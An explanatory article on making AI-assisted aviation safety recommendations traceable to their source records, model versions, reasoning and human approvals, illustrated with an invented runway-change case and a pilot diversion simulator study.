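# Tracing AI safety recommendations in aviation back to their data and reasoning

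## How aviation safety recommendations are made and where AI enters

An aviation safety recommendation is a proposal to change something in an operation so that an accident or incident becomes less likely. It may be as small as a note telling pilots what to expect at one airport, or as expensive as an early inspection of every pump of a certain type. Airlines, maintenance organisations, ground handlers and air traffic services (together, "operators") draft such proposals continually, mostly from records that their own staff and aircraft produce. Artificial intelligence now does part of this work by sorting incoming safety reports, picking unusual flights out of recorded data and drafting summaries that a manager may act on. Someone who later doubts a recommendation, or has to defend it, will want to trace it back to the records, software and reasoning behind it, and to the person who accepted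 it. The ability to do this is called traceability. How traceable a recommendation can be depends on how it was made and on how many pieces of software processed the information between the original records and the final text.

### The safety management cycle

Operators make most recommendations inside a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding hazards, judging risk, acting and checking the result. US law requires airlines, charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers to have one, though some have until May 2027 to comply. The federal rule, *Safety Management Systems* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR, 2015), defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Risk combines the severity and likelihood of the hazard's potential effect, and a risk control is anything that reduces or removes that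 effect. For example, a taxiway sign that has gone dark is a hazard, the risk depends on how bad a wrong turn there would be and how likely it is, and a new bulb is a risk control.

The cycle starts when an operator introduces or changes a system or procedure, or finds a hazard through its own monitoring. Staff describe the system and its surroundings, list the hazards in it, estimate the risk of each and decide whether the operator can accept that risk. If it can't, they design a control and, before introducing it, must judge whether it would make the risk acceptable. The operator then monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and runs a confidential reporting system for employees. If the control turns out not to work, or a new hazard appears, the cycle starts again.

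A recommendation normally proposes a control, so it rests on two earlier judgments, that a hazard exists and that the risk is too high to accept. AI output may have influenced either judgment even if a person wrote the whole recommendation.

Who acts on a recommendation depends on its subject. A head of flight operations might order a crew briefing, while a maintenance manager might order an inspection. The eCFR text requires each operator to state which levels of management have the authority to accept a safety risk, and to name an accountable executive. This executive has final authority over the operation, controls its money and staff, and retains "ultimate responsibility" for its safety performance. When the remedy lies with someone else, such as an airport, the operator must notify whoever could address the hazard.

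This arrangement does not allow software to be accountable for a decision, and people who work in the field do not seem to want it to be. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, reports that participants consistently rejected AI as a decision-maker in safety management. They also saw a risk that AI-supported analysis would make it unclear who is accountable for what. To address this, they proposed that operators decide, before a tool goes into use, who is responsible for the model's performance, the quality of its data, the human review and the follow-up.

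### The records that feed it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation across the EU, regards occurrence reports as the most important source of safety information. Staff file these written accounts of safety events or hazards under mandatory or voluntary schemes. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) explains that European law defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could if left uncorrected. Pilots, controllers, engineers, loaders and refuellers report to their own organisation, which passes reportable events on to the authority. The normal time limit is 72 hours from becoming aware of the event. Europe's central repository received more than 350,000 reports in 2024, the highest number since at least 2016. EASA considers a high reporting rate a good sign because it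 suggests that staff are willing to report.

An occurrence report usually has two parts. The first is a set of coded fields, such as the date, the aircraft type and the type of event, with values from a shared vocabulary (a taxonomy) so that authorities can compare reports across countries. The second is a narrative in the reporter's own words. Narratives vary enormously in how much useful detail they contain. EASA's safety magazine *Conversation Aviation* (2026) describes an airline whose crews file several reports of unstable approaches at the same airport. (An approach is unstable when the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height.) The early reports record only that the approach was unstable and the crew continued. Later ones mention late descent clearances, speed restrictions that made it hard to lose energy, and a reluctance to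 go around because of the traffic behind. An analyst who had only the early reports would probably recommend something about crew decision-making, but one who also had the later reports could consider the design of the approach and the habits of air traffic control.

Flight data monitoring (FDM), known in the United States as FOQA, is the routine analysis of parameters that the aircraft records, such as speed, height, engine power and flap position. Usually, software compares the recording with set limits and logs an event wherever the flight went outside them. FDM captures things that crews do not report, including some they never noticed. However, it shows almost nothing about why the aircraft did what it did.

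Other records fill in parts of the picture:

- Maintenance logs list faults, inspections and replaced parts.
- Air traffic data include aircraft tracks, clearances and the runway in use.
- Weather records show what conditions the crew faced.
- Manuals and regulations set out what people ought to have done, which an analyst needs in order to call anything a deviation.

Each type of data is stored in its own system, often with its own names for the same flight or airport. EASA's Data4Safety programme aims to combine several types on one analytical platform. EASA says the programme's early results include algorithms that find unstable approaches in FDM data.

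### The AI systems in use

Almost all the AI in this work is built with machine learning, in which developers train a model on many examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. A model version is the model with one fixed set of weights. Retraining on newer examples changes the weights and creates a new version, which may produce a different output for the same input.

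Operators have good reason to retrain their models, because procedures, fleets and reporting habits change and an old model gradually fits them less well. The Flight Safety Foundation paper recommends version control, periodic validation and set triggers for retraining. Retraining makes a recommendation harder to trace, because the classifier that labelled a crew report in March may not be the same model as the one in use in September.

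**Text classifiers** use the words of a report to assign it a label from a fixed list, often with a score for how well the label fits. Developers train them on reports that people have already labelled, for example as "unstable approach" or "not unstable approach". Safety departments use them to sort reports and decide which ones a person should read first. Clustering, a related method, groups similar reports without a list of labels, which makes it useful for hazards that do not yet have a category.

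**Anomaly detectors** take in flight parameters or other operational data and output the cases that differ most from the rest, such as odd approaches at a given airport. They do not need examples of unsafe operations, so they can find problems that no FDM limit covers. However, unusual cases are not necessarily unsafe. A detector will rightly flag a flight that leaves the published path to avoid a storm, for example. Someone with operational knowledge has to decide whether a flagged case is unsafe or only unusual.

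**Failure predictors** use sensor readings from engines, hydraulics and other components, together with the history of similar aircraft, to warn that a part may need inspection or replacement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the example of a slight rise in engine vibration. The rise might not prompt any maintenance by itself, but comparing it with what followed the same pattern on other aircraft can justify inspecting the part before it fails.

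**Traffic-planning tools** use weather, flight plans, expected demand and sometimes controller staffing to forecast congestion and suggest changes to routes or schedules. Their main purpose is often punctuality. For example, FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tool, is meant to cut delays rather than improve safety.

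**Large language models (LLMs)** are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Given a written request and any material the user supplies, they produce prose such as a summary, a draft or an answer to a question. An LLM on its own can draw only on its weights and that material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first fetches documents, such as crew reports or manual pages, and the LLM answers from them. With or without retrieval, an LLM can produce fluent text that is wrong or that presents a correlation as a cause.

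Unlike a classifier, an LLM lets the user ask a question for which no category exists. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, NASA researchers used LLMs this way to search pilots' narratives for the positive decisions and corrective actions that people take in unsafe situations. Most report categories exist to record what went wrong, so they tend to miss these decisions and actions.

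None of these systems works well on poorly maintained data. In *Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques*, a survey for the FAA, Gilbert, Lamont and Bell (2025) concluded that AI needs data science expertise and continuing investment in curated data stores. These are considerable demands on a small airline.

### What operators and regulators have deployed

The most modest deployments help people write reports. In 2026, Menzies Aviation, a ground-handling company that works at 347 airports in 65 countries, added a feature called AI Assist to MORSE, the SMS platform that holds its hazard reports, incident reports and investigations. According to Logupdate Africa's *Menzies Aviation integrates AI into its safety management system* (2026), AI Assist helps employees prepare reports and investigations, and a separate AI quality review checks incident reports for completeness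 and accuracy and suggests improvements. People still make safety-critical decisions. So far, the company only plans to explore using AI to look for patterns and contributing factors across incidents.

Menzies also published safety figures, including 46,950 hazards that its teams identified in 2025, up 29% on the year before. These figures measure how much staff report, not how well AI Assist works, and the 2025 count covers the year before the company announced the feature. AI Assist still matters for traceability because, if software helped to phrase a report, the "original record" that a later trace leads back to already contains some machine-written text.

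*Key Takeaways* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, summarises a February 2026 webinar in which Delta Air Lines described several models that its safety teams use every day. The models sort reports into the airline's own categories, summarise the narratives, remove personal details and flag elevated risks or trends. Staff can also question a conversational model that searches the sorted narratives and summarises a topic. Delta's claim that the tools save "hours and days of work" is believable, but it is the airline's own account and concerns speed, not accuracy. At the same event, the South American airline group LATAM presented personalised pre-flight alerts for pilots, built from crew, weather, sensor and flight data. LATAM recommends testing such alerts by comparing flights with and without them (an A/B trial), and reports early improvements in its safety indicators.

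Regulators have the same problem of volume. Rowan Powel, EASA's head of safety data management, set out the agency's plans in a 2025 presentation, *AI and Data 4 Safety*. EASA received 18,000 reports in 2024 from the organisations it oversees, including follow-up reports. Reporting across its member states had doubled in eight years, but staffing had not. EASA receives each report, encodes it in the standard taxonomy, allocates it to experts, updates it and stores it. The planned AI modules help with encoding and updating. One proposes a risk classification, including the category of accident the event might have led to and how many people it could have killed. Others extract topics, write summaries, fill in mandatory fields and highlight changes between two versions of a report. People still intervene, and EASA intends to keep retraining the models on their feedback.

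In his presentation, Powel raises a concern about what happens when both airlines and authorities use AI tools to process reports. A pilot's report may go through an AI tool and a safety department at the airline, then through another AI tool and other staff at the authority. The account of events may change at each stage, and Powel asks who would be changing it. He also asks whether consistent tools will make the data so uniform that important details disappear. Serious accidents tend to come from unusual circumstances, or from ordinary ones that combine in an unusual way, so a tool that performs well on thousands of routine reports could still lose the unusual detail in the one that mattered. Powel presents this as an open question and offers no measurements.

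### An invented example

The following case is invented, figures included, but every part of it resembles something that operators already do. An airline has given its safety department an assistant, an LLM with retrieval. The assistant can search crew reports that a text classifier has already labelled by topic, the log of FDM events, and the airline's manuals. In July 2026 a safety analyst asks it what stands out at one busy airport. It recommends that the airline brief crews, before they fly there, on late changes of landing runway. In support it makes five factual claims:

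1. Between January and June, 14 crew reports described a change of landing runway after the crew had already prepared for a different one.
2. In the same months FDM logged 62 unstable approaches at the airport.
3. Approaches with a late runway change were unstable more often than approaches without one.
4. The crews' main difficulty was reprogramming the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, in the time left.
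5. The operations manual requires crews to repeat the approach briefing when the runway changes.

The assistant cites the 14 reports for claims 1 and 4, the 62 FDM events for claims 2 and 3, and one paragraph of the manual for claim 5. The analyst reviews the text and sends it to the head of flight operations, who has the authority to accept it. If she does, the training department writes the briefing and the pilots read it.

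The recommendation is plausible. EASA makes much the same point about real operations, where late changes to clearances and expectations give crews less chance to set up the flight management system, control their speed and stabilise the approach. But the records cited must still support the claims, and claim 3 already looks weak. An FDM event of this kind shows that an approach was unstable, but not whether a controller had just changed the runway, and a list of unstable approaches contains no stable ones to compare them with. To check the claim, the analyst would need air traffic data and a count of all approaches in those six months, neither of which the assistant cited.

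## What it means to trace a recommendation

Before accepting the recommendation, the head of flight operations in the runway-change example might ask whether anyone can trace it. She could mean at least five things: which crew reports the assistant searched, whether the manual contains the paragraph the assistant cites, which version of the software wrote the text, why the assistant recommended a crew briefing, or who in the safety department has already agreed. An airline may be able to answer only one of these questions.

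### Five links

Each question concerns a different link between the recommendation and something else:

1. The data link runs from an output to operational records. Which reports, flight recordings or logs went into it?
2. The citation link runs from a statement to a document or record. What supports this particular statement?
3. The model link runs from an output to a model version and its training data. Exactly which model produced this, and what had it learned from?
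4. The reasoning link runs from an output to the process behind it. What led the system to this output and not another?
5. The decision link runs from a recommendation to the people who handled it. Who accepted, changed or rejected it, on what authority and for what reasons?

The data link and the citation link both end at records, so people often confuse them. If the assistant fetched 40 crew reports and cited 14, the data link covers all 40, because any of them could have affected the text. The citation link covers only the 14 and depends on what they contain. A record can change a recommendation without justifying it, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers record the work of LLM-based systems, offers a test for telling support from influence. A passage supports a claim if someone reading only the two would judge that it does, even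 if the system never opened the passage. Finding out whether the passage influenced the output requires removing it and running the system again.

The survey also distinguishes links by how they were created. The software around a model can log which files it fetched, and anyone can check the log. A citation written by an LLM is the weakest kind of evidence because it is only the system's own declaration. Even a more detailed log cannot establish that a passage supports a claim or changed the answer. An airline that needs to know those things would do better to spend money on human checks and the ability to rerun the system.

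A log entry such as "topic classifier, version 4" identifies the model only as long as nobody replaces the file behind the name. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, contrasts such labels with a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that deliver software and AI models. None of them, by default, recorded a single digest covering the model version, its instructions, its tools and its retrieval settings together. Of the 27 platforms built for AI, 16 recorded version numbers. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it measures what vendors document, which may be less than what their products can do.

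Tracing even a simple classifier's decisions takes more than a version number. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, points out that classifiers have no prompts to save, but their decisions still depend on the saved weights, how software prepared the input and the rule that turns a score into an action. If the airline's classifier labels a report "runway change" at any score above 0.6, and someone lowers the threshold to 0.5, the number of labeled reports might rise from 14 to 19 without any change to the model.

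The reasoning link is harder to trace because an LLM's explanation is itself an output. It takes separate tests to establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the answer.

The decision link lies mostly outside the software. SayFlight's *Data Provenance Is Not Enough. Regulated Operators Need Decision Provenance* describes a flight held up by an unresolved maintenance fault. An AI assistant correctly finds the conditions under which the aircraft may fly with the fault. The dispatcher suggests a different route to avoid icing. The assigned captain isn't comfortable and chooses to delay, but the captain due to take over later is willing to fly, and the director of operations agrees. Most operators would log only a delay and a completed flight. They could prove that the assistant used the current rules and still have no record of why two qualified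 captains judged the same conditions differently. SayFlight is a consultancy that sells a framework for recording such decisions, so it has an interest in presenting this gap as large. Still, the example is plausible, and none of the first four links would supply the captains' reasons.

### Accuracy and other things that traceability is not

Suppose one of the 14 crew reports is mistaken. The captain wrote that the controller changed the runway during the approach, but the tower recording shows that the controller announced the change twenty minutes earlier and the crew missed it. The airline can trace the recommendation to the report, the report to the flight, and the flight to the captain. This trace is complete even though the runway change did not happen as reported, and it gives the airline a place to look for the error.

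The opposite case is a correct warning that nobody can trace. A failure predictor flags a hydraulic pump, and engineers remove it and find a crack. But the supplier has since retrained the model and kept neither the old version nor the sensor readings behind the warning. Nobody knows which reading triggered it, so the maintenance manager can't tell whether to pull the same pump from thirty other aircraft. Regulators have a related concern about onboard software. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that high accuracy alone does not satisfy certification.

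*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a model's behaviour. An airline might have every input, version number and approval behind an anomaly score and still not understand why the score was high. Traceability is also broader than explainability because it includes how people built the system and for what purpose, a point central to *Outlining Traceability* (2021).

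A result is reproducible if the same inputs give the same output. LLMs often word an answer differently on a second run, but the airline can still trace July's recommendation if it saved the inputs, settings and text. An assistant that returns the same unsourced sentence every time is reproducible, but the sentence can't be traced to anything.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what accountability needs: identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, supported by traceable records. A log may accurately show that the account "safety_admin" approved a recommendation but fail to identify the person responsible if six people share the password. Accountability can also exist without a complete trace, because the accountable executive remains responsible for the operation's safety even if nobody can reconstruct how a recommendation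 came about.

Azarang also distinguishes traceability, which concerns how things relate, from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to go ahead. Only a test of justifiability can find the evidence inadequate. In the runway example, Claim 3, that approaches with a late runway change were unstable more often, links to 62 real FDM events. An analyst who follows that link should conclude that the events can't support the comparison and send the draft back.

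### The older meaning in certified aircraft software

Aviation engineers already use "traceability" in a stricter sense. DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, requires developers to link requirements, code and tests. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the requirements for level A, which covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Developers must link four layers in both directions: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. They must also link the requirements to test cases.

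In a simplified example, a high-level requirement might require the software to warn the crew if the landing gear is up below a certain height. The low-level requirement gives the exact height, the sensor signals and the output that must switch on, so that a programmer can write the code with no further information. The programmer writes a function that does this and typically puts the requirement's number in a comment above it. A tester then feeds in a low height with the gear up and checks that the warning appears.

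Tracing these links forwards catches different mistakes from tracing them backwards. NASA's software engineering handbook explains that a design element with no matching code points to missing functionality, and code with no parent design element points to extra functionality.

Tracing a safety recommendation is quite different from tracing software under DO-178C. DO-178C links describe a product, and engineers complete them before it flies. A recommendation's trace describes a single output and includes operational records that did not exist when developers built the software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that code and requirements share a formal basis that ordinary language lacks. This slightly overstates the difference, since engineers write many high-level requirements in prose. But low-level requirements are at least exact enough to test code against, while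 a recommendation such as "Brief crews on late runway changes" has no equivalent test.

### Why learned weights have no line-by-line counterpart

In conventional software, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves. A trained model also contains ordinary code, but most of its behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody wrote any of them to meet a particular requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that this is to be expected, because developers turn to a neural network when they can't break a task down into precise steps. If they could write low-level requirements for recognising a pedestrian, they could write the program too. A tool could perhaps list the training examples that most affected a given weight, but a reviewer would learn little from the list, because nobody could interpret what one artificial neuron does.

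Aravantinos and Diehl proposed tracing what determines a network's weights: the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, including software versions and random seeds. They also wanted developers to link each new version of a network to the previous one, with a measurement showing that it was better. They admitted that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last attempt and claiming it was the first. A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and one reviewer objected that linking data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network meets those requirements. The objection is fair, but that confidence should come from testing rather than traceability.

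*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times. No formula connects the readings to the weight, so the team could not specify the right output for a given input and set statistical requirements instead. The average error had to stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and on test data it was 1.9%.

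The team kept conventional traceability for the surrounding code and treated the weights as a separate data file. The software verifies the file's checksum before the model runs. This can show that the right weights are on board and that they passed the tests, but not why any individual weight has its value. The team assumed level C, well below level A, the strictest, so the project does not establish what a level A function would need.

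The engineers also required the model on the aircraft computer to give exactly the same output as the trained original. It did so with eight of nine combinations of hardware, compiler and number format. With the ninth, the output differed because the processor instructions rounded numbers differently, even though the engineers could trace that version completely.

The runway example uses both kinds of software. An analyst can trace each unstable approach logged by the FDM software to the written limit that the aircraft exceeded. When the text classifier labels a crew report "runway change", the analyst can find the classifier's version, training reports and score limit, but no rule that explains the label. So claim 2, the count of unstable approaches, is easier to trace than claim 1, the count of crew reports.

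### Recording the links as a graph

The five links need a common format, or each system will record its part differently. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published one in *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a report, a file or a model version. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. Named relations record that an activity *used* an entity, that an entity *was generated by* an activity, or that an entity *was attributed to* an agent. Two more record which agent had a role in an activity and which agent acted on behalf of another.

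Each row below reads as a sentence, and together the rows form a PROV graph of the runway example, assuming the head of flight operations accepts the recommendation.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Each crew report | was attributed to | the pilot who filed it |
| The labelling run | used | the crew reports and one classifier version |
| The labelled reports | were generated by | the labelling run |
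| The drafting step | used | 14 labelled reports, 62 FDM events, one manual paragraph, the analyst's question and one LLM version |
| The draft | was generated by | the drafting step |
| The drafting step | was associated with | the assistant |
| The assistant | acted on behalf of | the safety analyst |
| The analyst's review | used | the draft |
| The reviewed recommendation | was generated by | the analyst's review |
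| The acceptance step | used | the reviewed recommendation |
| The decision | was generated by | the acceptance step |
| The decision | was attributed to | the head of flight operations |

A reader can trace the decision back through the review and the draft to the pilots. The graph also shows details that a summary would leave out. For example, if the airline retrained its classifier in April, there must be two labelling runs using different versions of the classifier, and the count of 14 combines their results.

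PROV does not show whether the evidence is good. W3C warns that an activity may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter can mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. Wang and colleagues add that PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts". The graph therefore connects claims 2 and 3 to the 62 FDM events in the same way, although the events can establish only claim 2.

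PROV also leaves out some details of work with LLMs. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models do not specify how to record prompts, corrections, rejected suggestions or human validation. Some extensions cover part of this. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), for instance, adds prompts, responses and decisions to the graph. An airline would still have to decide to keep the sentences the analyst deleted, which may be the best evidence that she read the draft critically.

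### Two simple measures

Coverage is the share of claims that have an unbroken path to a source. In the runway recommendation, every claim except claim 3 leads to records of a kind that could support it, so coverage is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

That figure depends heavily on how the analyst counts. If any citation qualifies as a path, claim 3 has one and coverage rises to 100%. If the assistant had split claim 1 into six monthly claims, nine of ten claims would have a path, and coverage would be 90% for the same evidence. Coverage also gives every claim equal weight, although the case for a briefing is much weaker without claim 3, which connects runway changes to unstable approaches. Nor does coverage account for what the assistant left out, such as reports from crews who handled a late change without trouble.

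Chain integrity is the probability that every link in a path holds. If the links fail independently, it is the product of their individual probabilities of holding. The path from a pilot's report to claim 1 has four links: the airline removes the pilot's identity from a copy, the classifier labels the copy, the assistant fetches it, and the text cites it. If each link holds 95% of the time, the whole path holds only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). To get the whole path back to 95%, each link would have to hold about 98.7% of the time.

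The product doesn't show which link is weak. Four links at 0.95 give the same result as three perfect links followed by one at 0.81, but the repairs would be quite different. The product also assumes that the links fail independently, which is a strong assumption. The path holds 95% of the time if the four failures always occur together, and 80% of the time if no two ever coincide, so 0.81 is close to the worst case for a single path. Across many recommendations, the danger is a shared fault, such as a bad table matching reports to flights, which could break hundreds of paths on the same day.

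Multiplying probabilities also makes sense only for steps in a sequence. Claim 1 instead rests on 14 reports in parallel. If each report has a 95% chance of an intact path, the chance that all 14 paths are intact is only about 49%, but losing one report would barely weaken the claim.

An auditor can estimate the probabilities for logged steps by taking 200 reports, trying to follow each one, and counting the successes. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a passage supports a statement, and Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such judgements separately from anything an auditor can confirm in a log. They also found no agreed definition for measures of how complete a trace is. Completeness is hard to measure partly because the missing parts of a trace are unrecorded. They suggest running the system inside test software that records everything, then comparing that record with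 the trace. An operator could try this on a small scale with test reports whose contents and route through the system it already knows.

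## Why operators ask for traceable recommendations

Tracing a recommendation costs money because an airline has to store inputs, keep old model versions and pay people to compare citations with the records behind them. People in aviation give four reasons for doing it: someone has to defend the decision, errors need correcting, staff want to see how the airline uses their data, and users have to judge when to rely on an output. The evidence for the first three is almost entirely professional opinion. Experiments mainly address the fourth, and most were done outside aviation.

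### Someone has to defend the decision

The argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. A named person accepts the recommendation and answers for it.
2. To answer for it, that person must be able to give grounds to an auditor, investigator or regulator.
3. When software did part of the work, the grounds include what the software used and what it did.
4. So the person needs a trace of the software's part.

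US rules already require operators to state who may accept a safety risk. Flight Safety Foundation lists 40 points from discussions at the Brussels forum, including the risk that AI outputs will be hard to defend in audits and investigations if nobody can trace the model's logic or the data lineage. Data lineage is the path of the data from the original records through every copy and calculation. The foundation does not present its list as a consensus among the participating organisations.

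The foundation's advice on this point also seems to contain a printing error. The safeguard beside the item repeats the cybersecurity safeguard word for word, so it recommends access controls and monitoring for tampering with training data. Only the audit logs it mentions would help a manager much in answering an auditor. The foundation gives more useful advice under other items, where it suggests that operators track data lineage and keep original safety reports next to any AI summary or classification.

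Pilots' associations make the argument more forcefully. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* is a December 2025 joint position paper from the European pilots' association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA). It holds that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions, they must keep matching control, understanding and authority. The associations consider "black box" systems, whose inputs and processing nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control or in maintenance. They also want it to be possible to reconstruct what a system showed a person at any given time. In the runway example, a saved copy of the assistant's draft would meet that demand, even if nobody understood the model. The associations have an interest here because they represent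 people who could be blamed for a bad output, but the argument appeals to that same interest.

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey that EASA kept open for three weeks, until January 2024. The 231 valid respondents were all aviation professionals who work with AI or are affected by it. They read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance in each on a scale from 1 to 7.

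The scenario closest to a safety recommendation concerns maintenance. A drone scans an aircraft's structure, and an AI system turns the scan into a green, amber or red light. The engineer, who can no longer inspect the structure by the old methods, has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy. Of the 199 people who answered the acceptance question, 49% leaned towards accepting this and 35% leaned against. Berlenga sorted the reasons given by those who leaned against it into 283 items. Of these, 105 concerned effects on people, including 17 about where responsibility begins and ends and 17 about managing accountability. Only 39 concerned explainability. One respondent imagined an accident caused by a crack the system had missed and asked, "my signature is still there so would I be charged with neglect?"

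The average rating across all eight scenarios was 4.4. This is the average of comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28), but EASA (2025) describes it in its press release as the professionals' acceptance of AI. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 that Berlenga uses, so the respondents were less positive than the report suggests. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario, but the report gives the proportion as two thirds.

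EASA recruited partly through its own AI community, so the survey is decent evidence only that accountability troubles people who know something about AI. It is weak evidence about traceability, because none of the scenarios involved a recommendation from a safety department. The survey also complicates the first premise. Asked who should be responsible and accountable in work shared with an AI system, respondents ranked the organisation that deploys the system first (34% for responsibility, 39% for accountability) and the human end user last (13% and 6%). If they are right, the airline needs the trace at least as much as the person who signs.

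The third premise is the easiest to attack. The head of flight operations could ignore the assistant's draft, read the 14 crew reports herself and decide for herself that a briefing is worthwhile. She could then defend the decision without knowing anything about the software, except perhaps how it chose those 14 reports. So the argument is stronger the more of the work she leaves to the tool. A manager who accepts a two-page summary of 400 reports needs a good trace, because she has no other way to justify her decision.

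### Finding where an error came from

Suppose a pilot disputes the assistant's count of 14 late runway changes, and an analyst finds only nine. The five extra reports might be duplicates, filed once by the captain and again by the first officer. The classifier might have mislabelled them, perhaps after someone lowered its score threshold. Or the assistant might have fetched reports from a different airport with a similar name. The cause determines what to fix and which other recommendations to check. Duplicates would inflate counts throughout the airline, while a bad search might have affected only this draft.

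One reason to ask for traceable recommendations is to correct errors. Some outputs will be wrong, and the right repair depends on where the fault entered, which nobody can tell without a trace. ECA and IFALPA make a similar argument when they ask for the workings of an AI system to be accessible after a failure and whenever someone wants to improve it. The Flight Safety Foundation paper focuses more on the data than on the model. It warns that delayed, corrupted or inconsistent data can introduce hidden risks, and recommends automated alerts that catch these problems before anyone uses the output.

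People can correct an error without knowing its origin. The analyst can throw the draft away, and a developer can reduce a classifier's error rate by retraining it on examples it got wrong, without learning why it failed. But without a trace, the airline can't work out which other decisions share the fault. That may matter more than fixing the original error, since the training department may already have written three briefings from the same bad count.

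### Showing staff how their data is used

Occurrence reporting depends on people's willingness to report. According to ECA and IFALPA, pilots accept flight data monitoring on condition that the data serves only safety monitoring and investigation, stays confidential, and does not leave the monitoring programme without further specific consent. The associations want separate collective consent before anyone uses such data for AI, periodic oversight, and a share of any commercial value for the people who generated the data.

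Traceability helps operators keep receiving useful data from staff. Staff supply it only while they believe that the operator uses it as agreed, and they can check this only if they, or someone they trust, can see where the data went. An operator that cannot show this is asking staff to take its word, and it may receive fewer and vaguer reports.

Some evidence suggests that the belief is fragile. In one scenario from EASA's survey, an AI system monitored a pilot's heart, brain activity and eye movements during a flight. Of the 174 people who said whether they trusted that the data would stay private, 44% leaned towards distrust and 37% towards trust. However, body sensors are much more intrusive than a record of flap positions, and the survey measured attitudes, not reporting. None of this establishes that pilots report less when an airline introduces AI, or more when it shows them what it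 did with their reports.

The other arguments for traceability involve working back from a recommendation to the records, as an auditor does. Consent also requires tracing forward, because a pilot who has filed a report wants to find every summary, model and recommendation that used it. The same graph can be used for both if the airline recorded the links properly.

A complete trace also leads back to the pilot. ECA and IFALPA call for full traceability of AI decisions and, in the same paper, for protection against the use of flight data in criminal or administrative proceedings. The Flight Safety Foundation paper also says that operators should prevent the use of safety AI outputs for inappropriate discipline. These demands are compatible only if most people who follow a trace cannot identify the pilot. An airline that makes recommendations traceable without restricting access to names could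 lose the trust that traceability was meant to build.

### Knowing when to rely on an output

A useful tool is right often enough that people stop checking it, even though it still makes mistakes they should catch. The Flight Safety Foundation paper warns that people may trust a tool too little to use it, or so much that they rely on it when it is wrong. ECA and IFALPA ask for "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system in proportion to what it can do. They object to campaigns that promote trust in AI for its own sake.

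Traceability should help with calibration if seeing the evidence lets people tell good outputs from bad ones, and if people look at the evidence when they can. Both conditions are claims about behaviour, so researchers can test them.

#### Pilots choosing where to divert

The closest aviation experiment is by Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*. They put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, one at a time, in a flight simulator with a tablet that compared nearby airports. In one scenario, the crew of a flight from Egypt to Hamburg learns about an hour before landing that a power cut has closed Hamburg. The tool's top recommendation is Hanover, the usual alternative, but the tool does not take traffic into account, and Hanover is filling up because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land.

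Each pilot used one of four versions of the tool. The researchers counted how many chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only, no AI support | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations once the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems at each airport from normal flight onwards, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
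| Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between one and six pilots is statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided test). But with only eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain: the estimate is a sixfold increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the version without AI. The measure may also overstate how well the pilots without AI did, because two of them avoided Hanover for reasons unrelated to traffic. If we count only the pilots who gave traffic as a reason, the totals are five of eight without AI and two of eight with recommendations alone, which still suggests harm, but less of it.

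The tool displayed its criteria above each column, coloured the values that failed them, and let pilots edit the criteria. The researchers had also told everyone that the AI used only the data in the table. Most pilots who got recommendations alone still followed them when information outside the table mattered, even though this scenario had no time pressure.

The experiment can't show whether transparency works, because no group received recommendations with the criteria hidden. The AI was also a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a trained model. The Hanover case does expose a gap in the argument for traceability. A trace lists what went into an output, but the mistake here was an omission, so a pilot could have followed every link correctly and still not have considered traffic.

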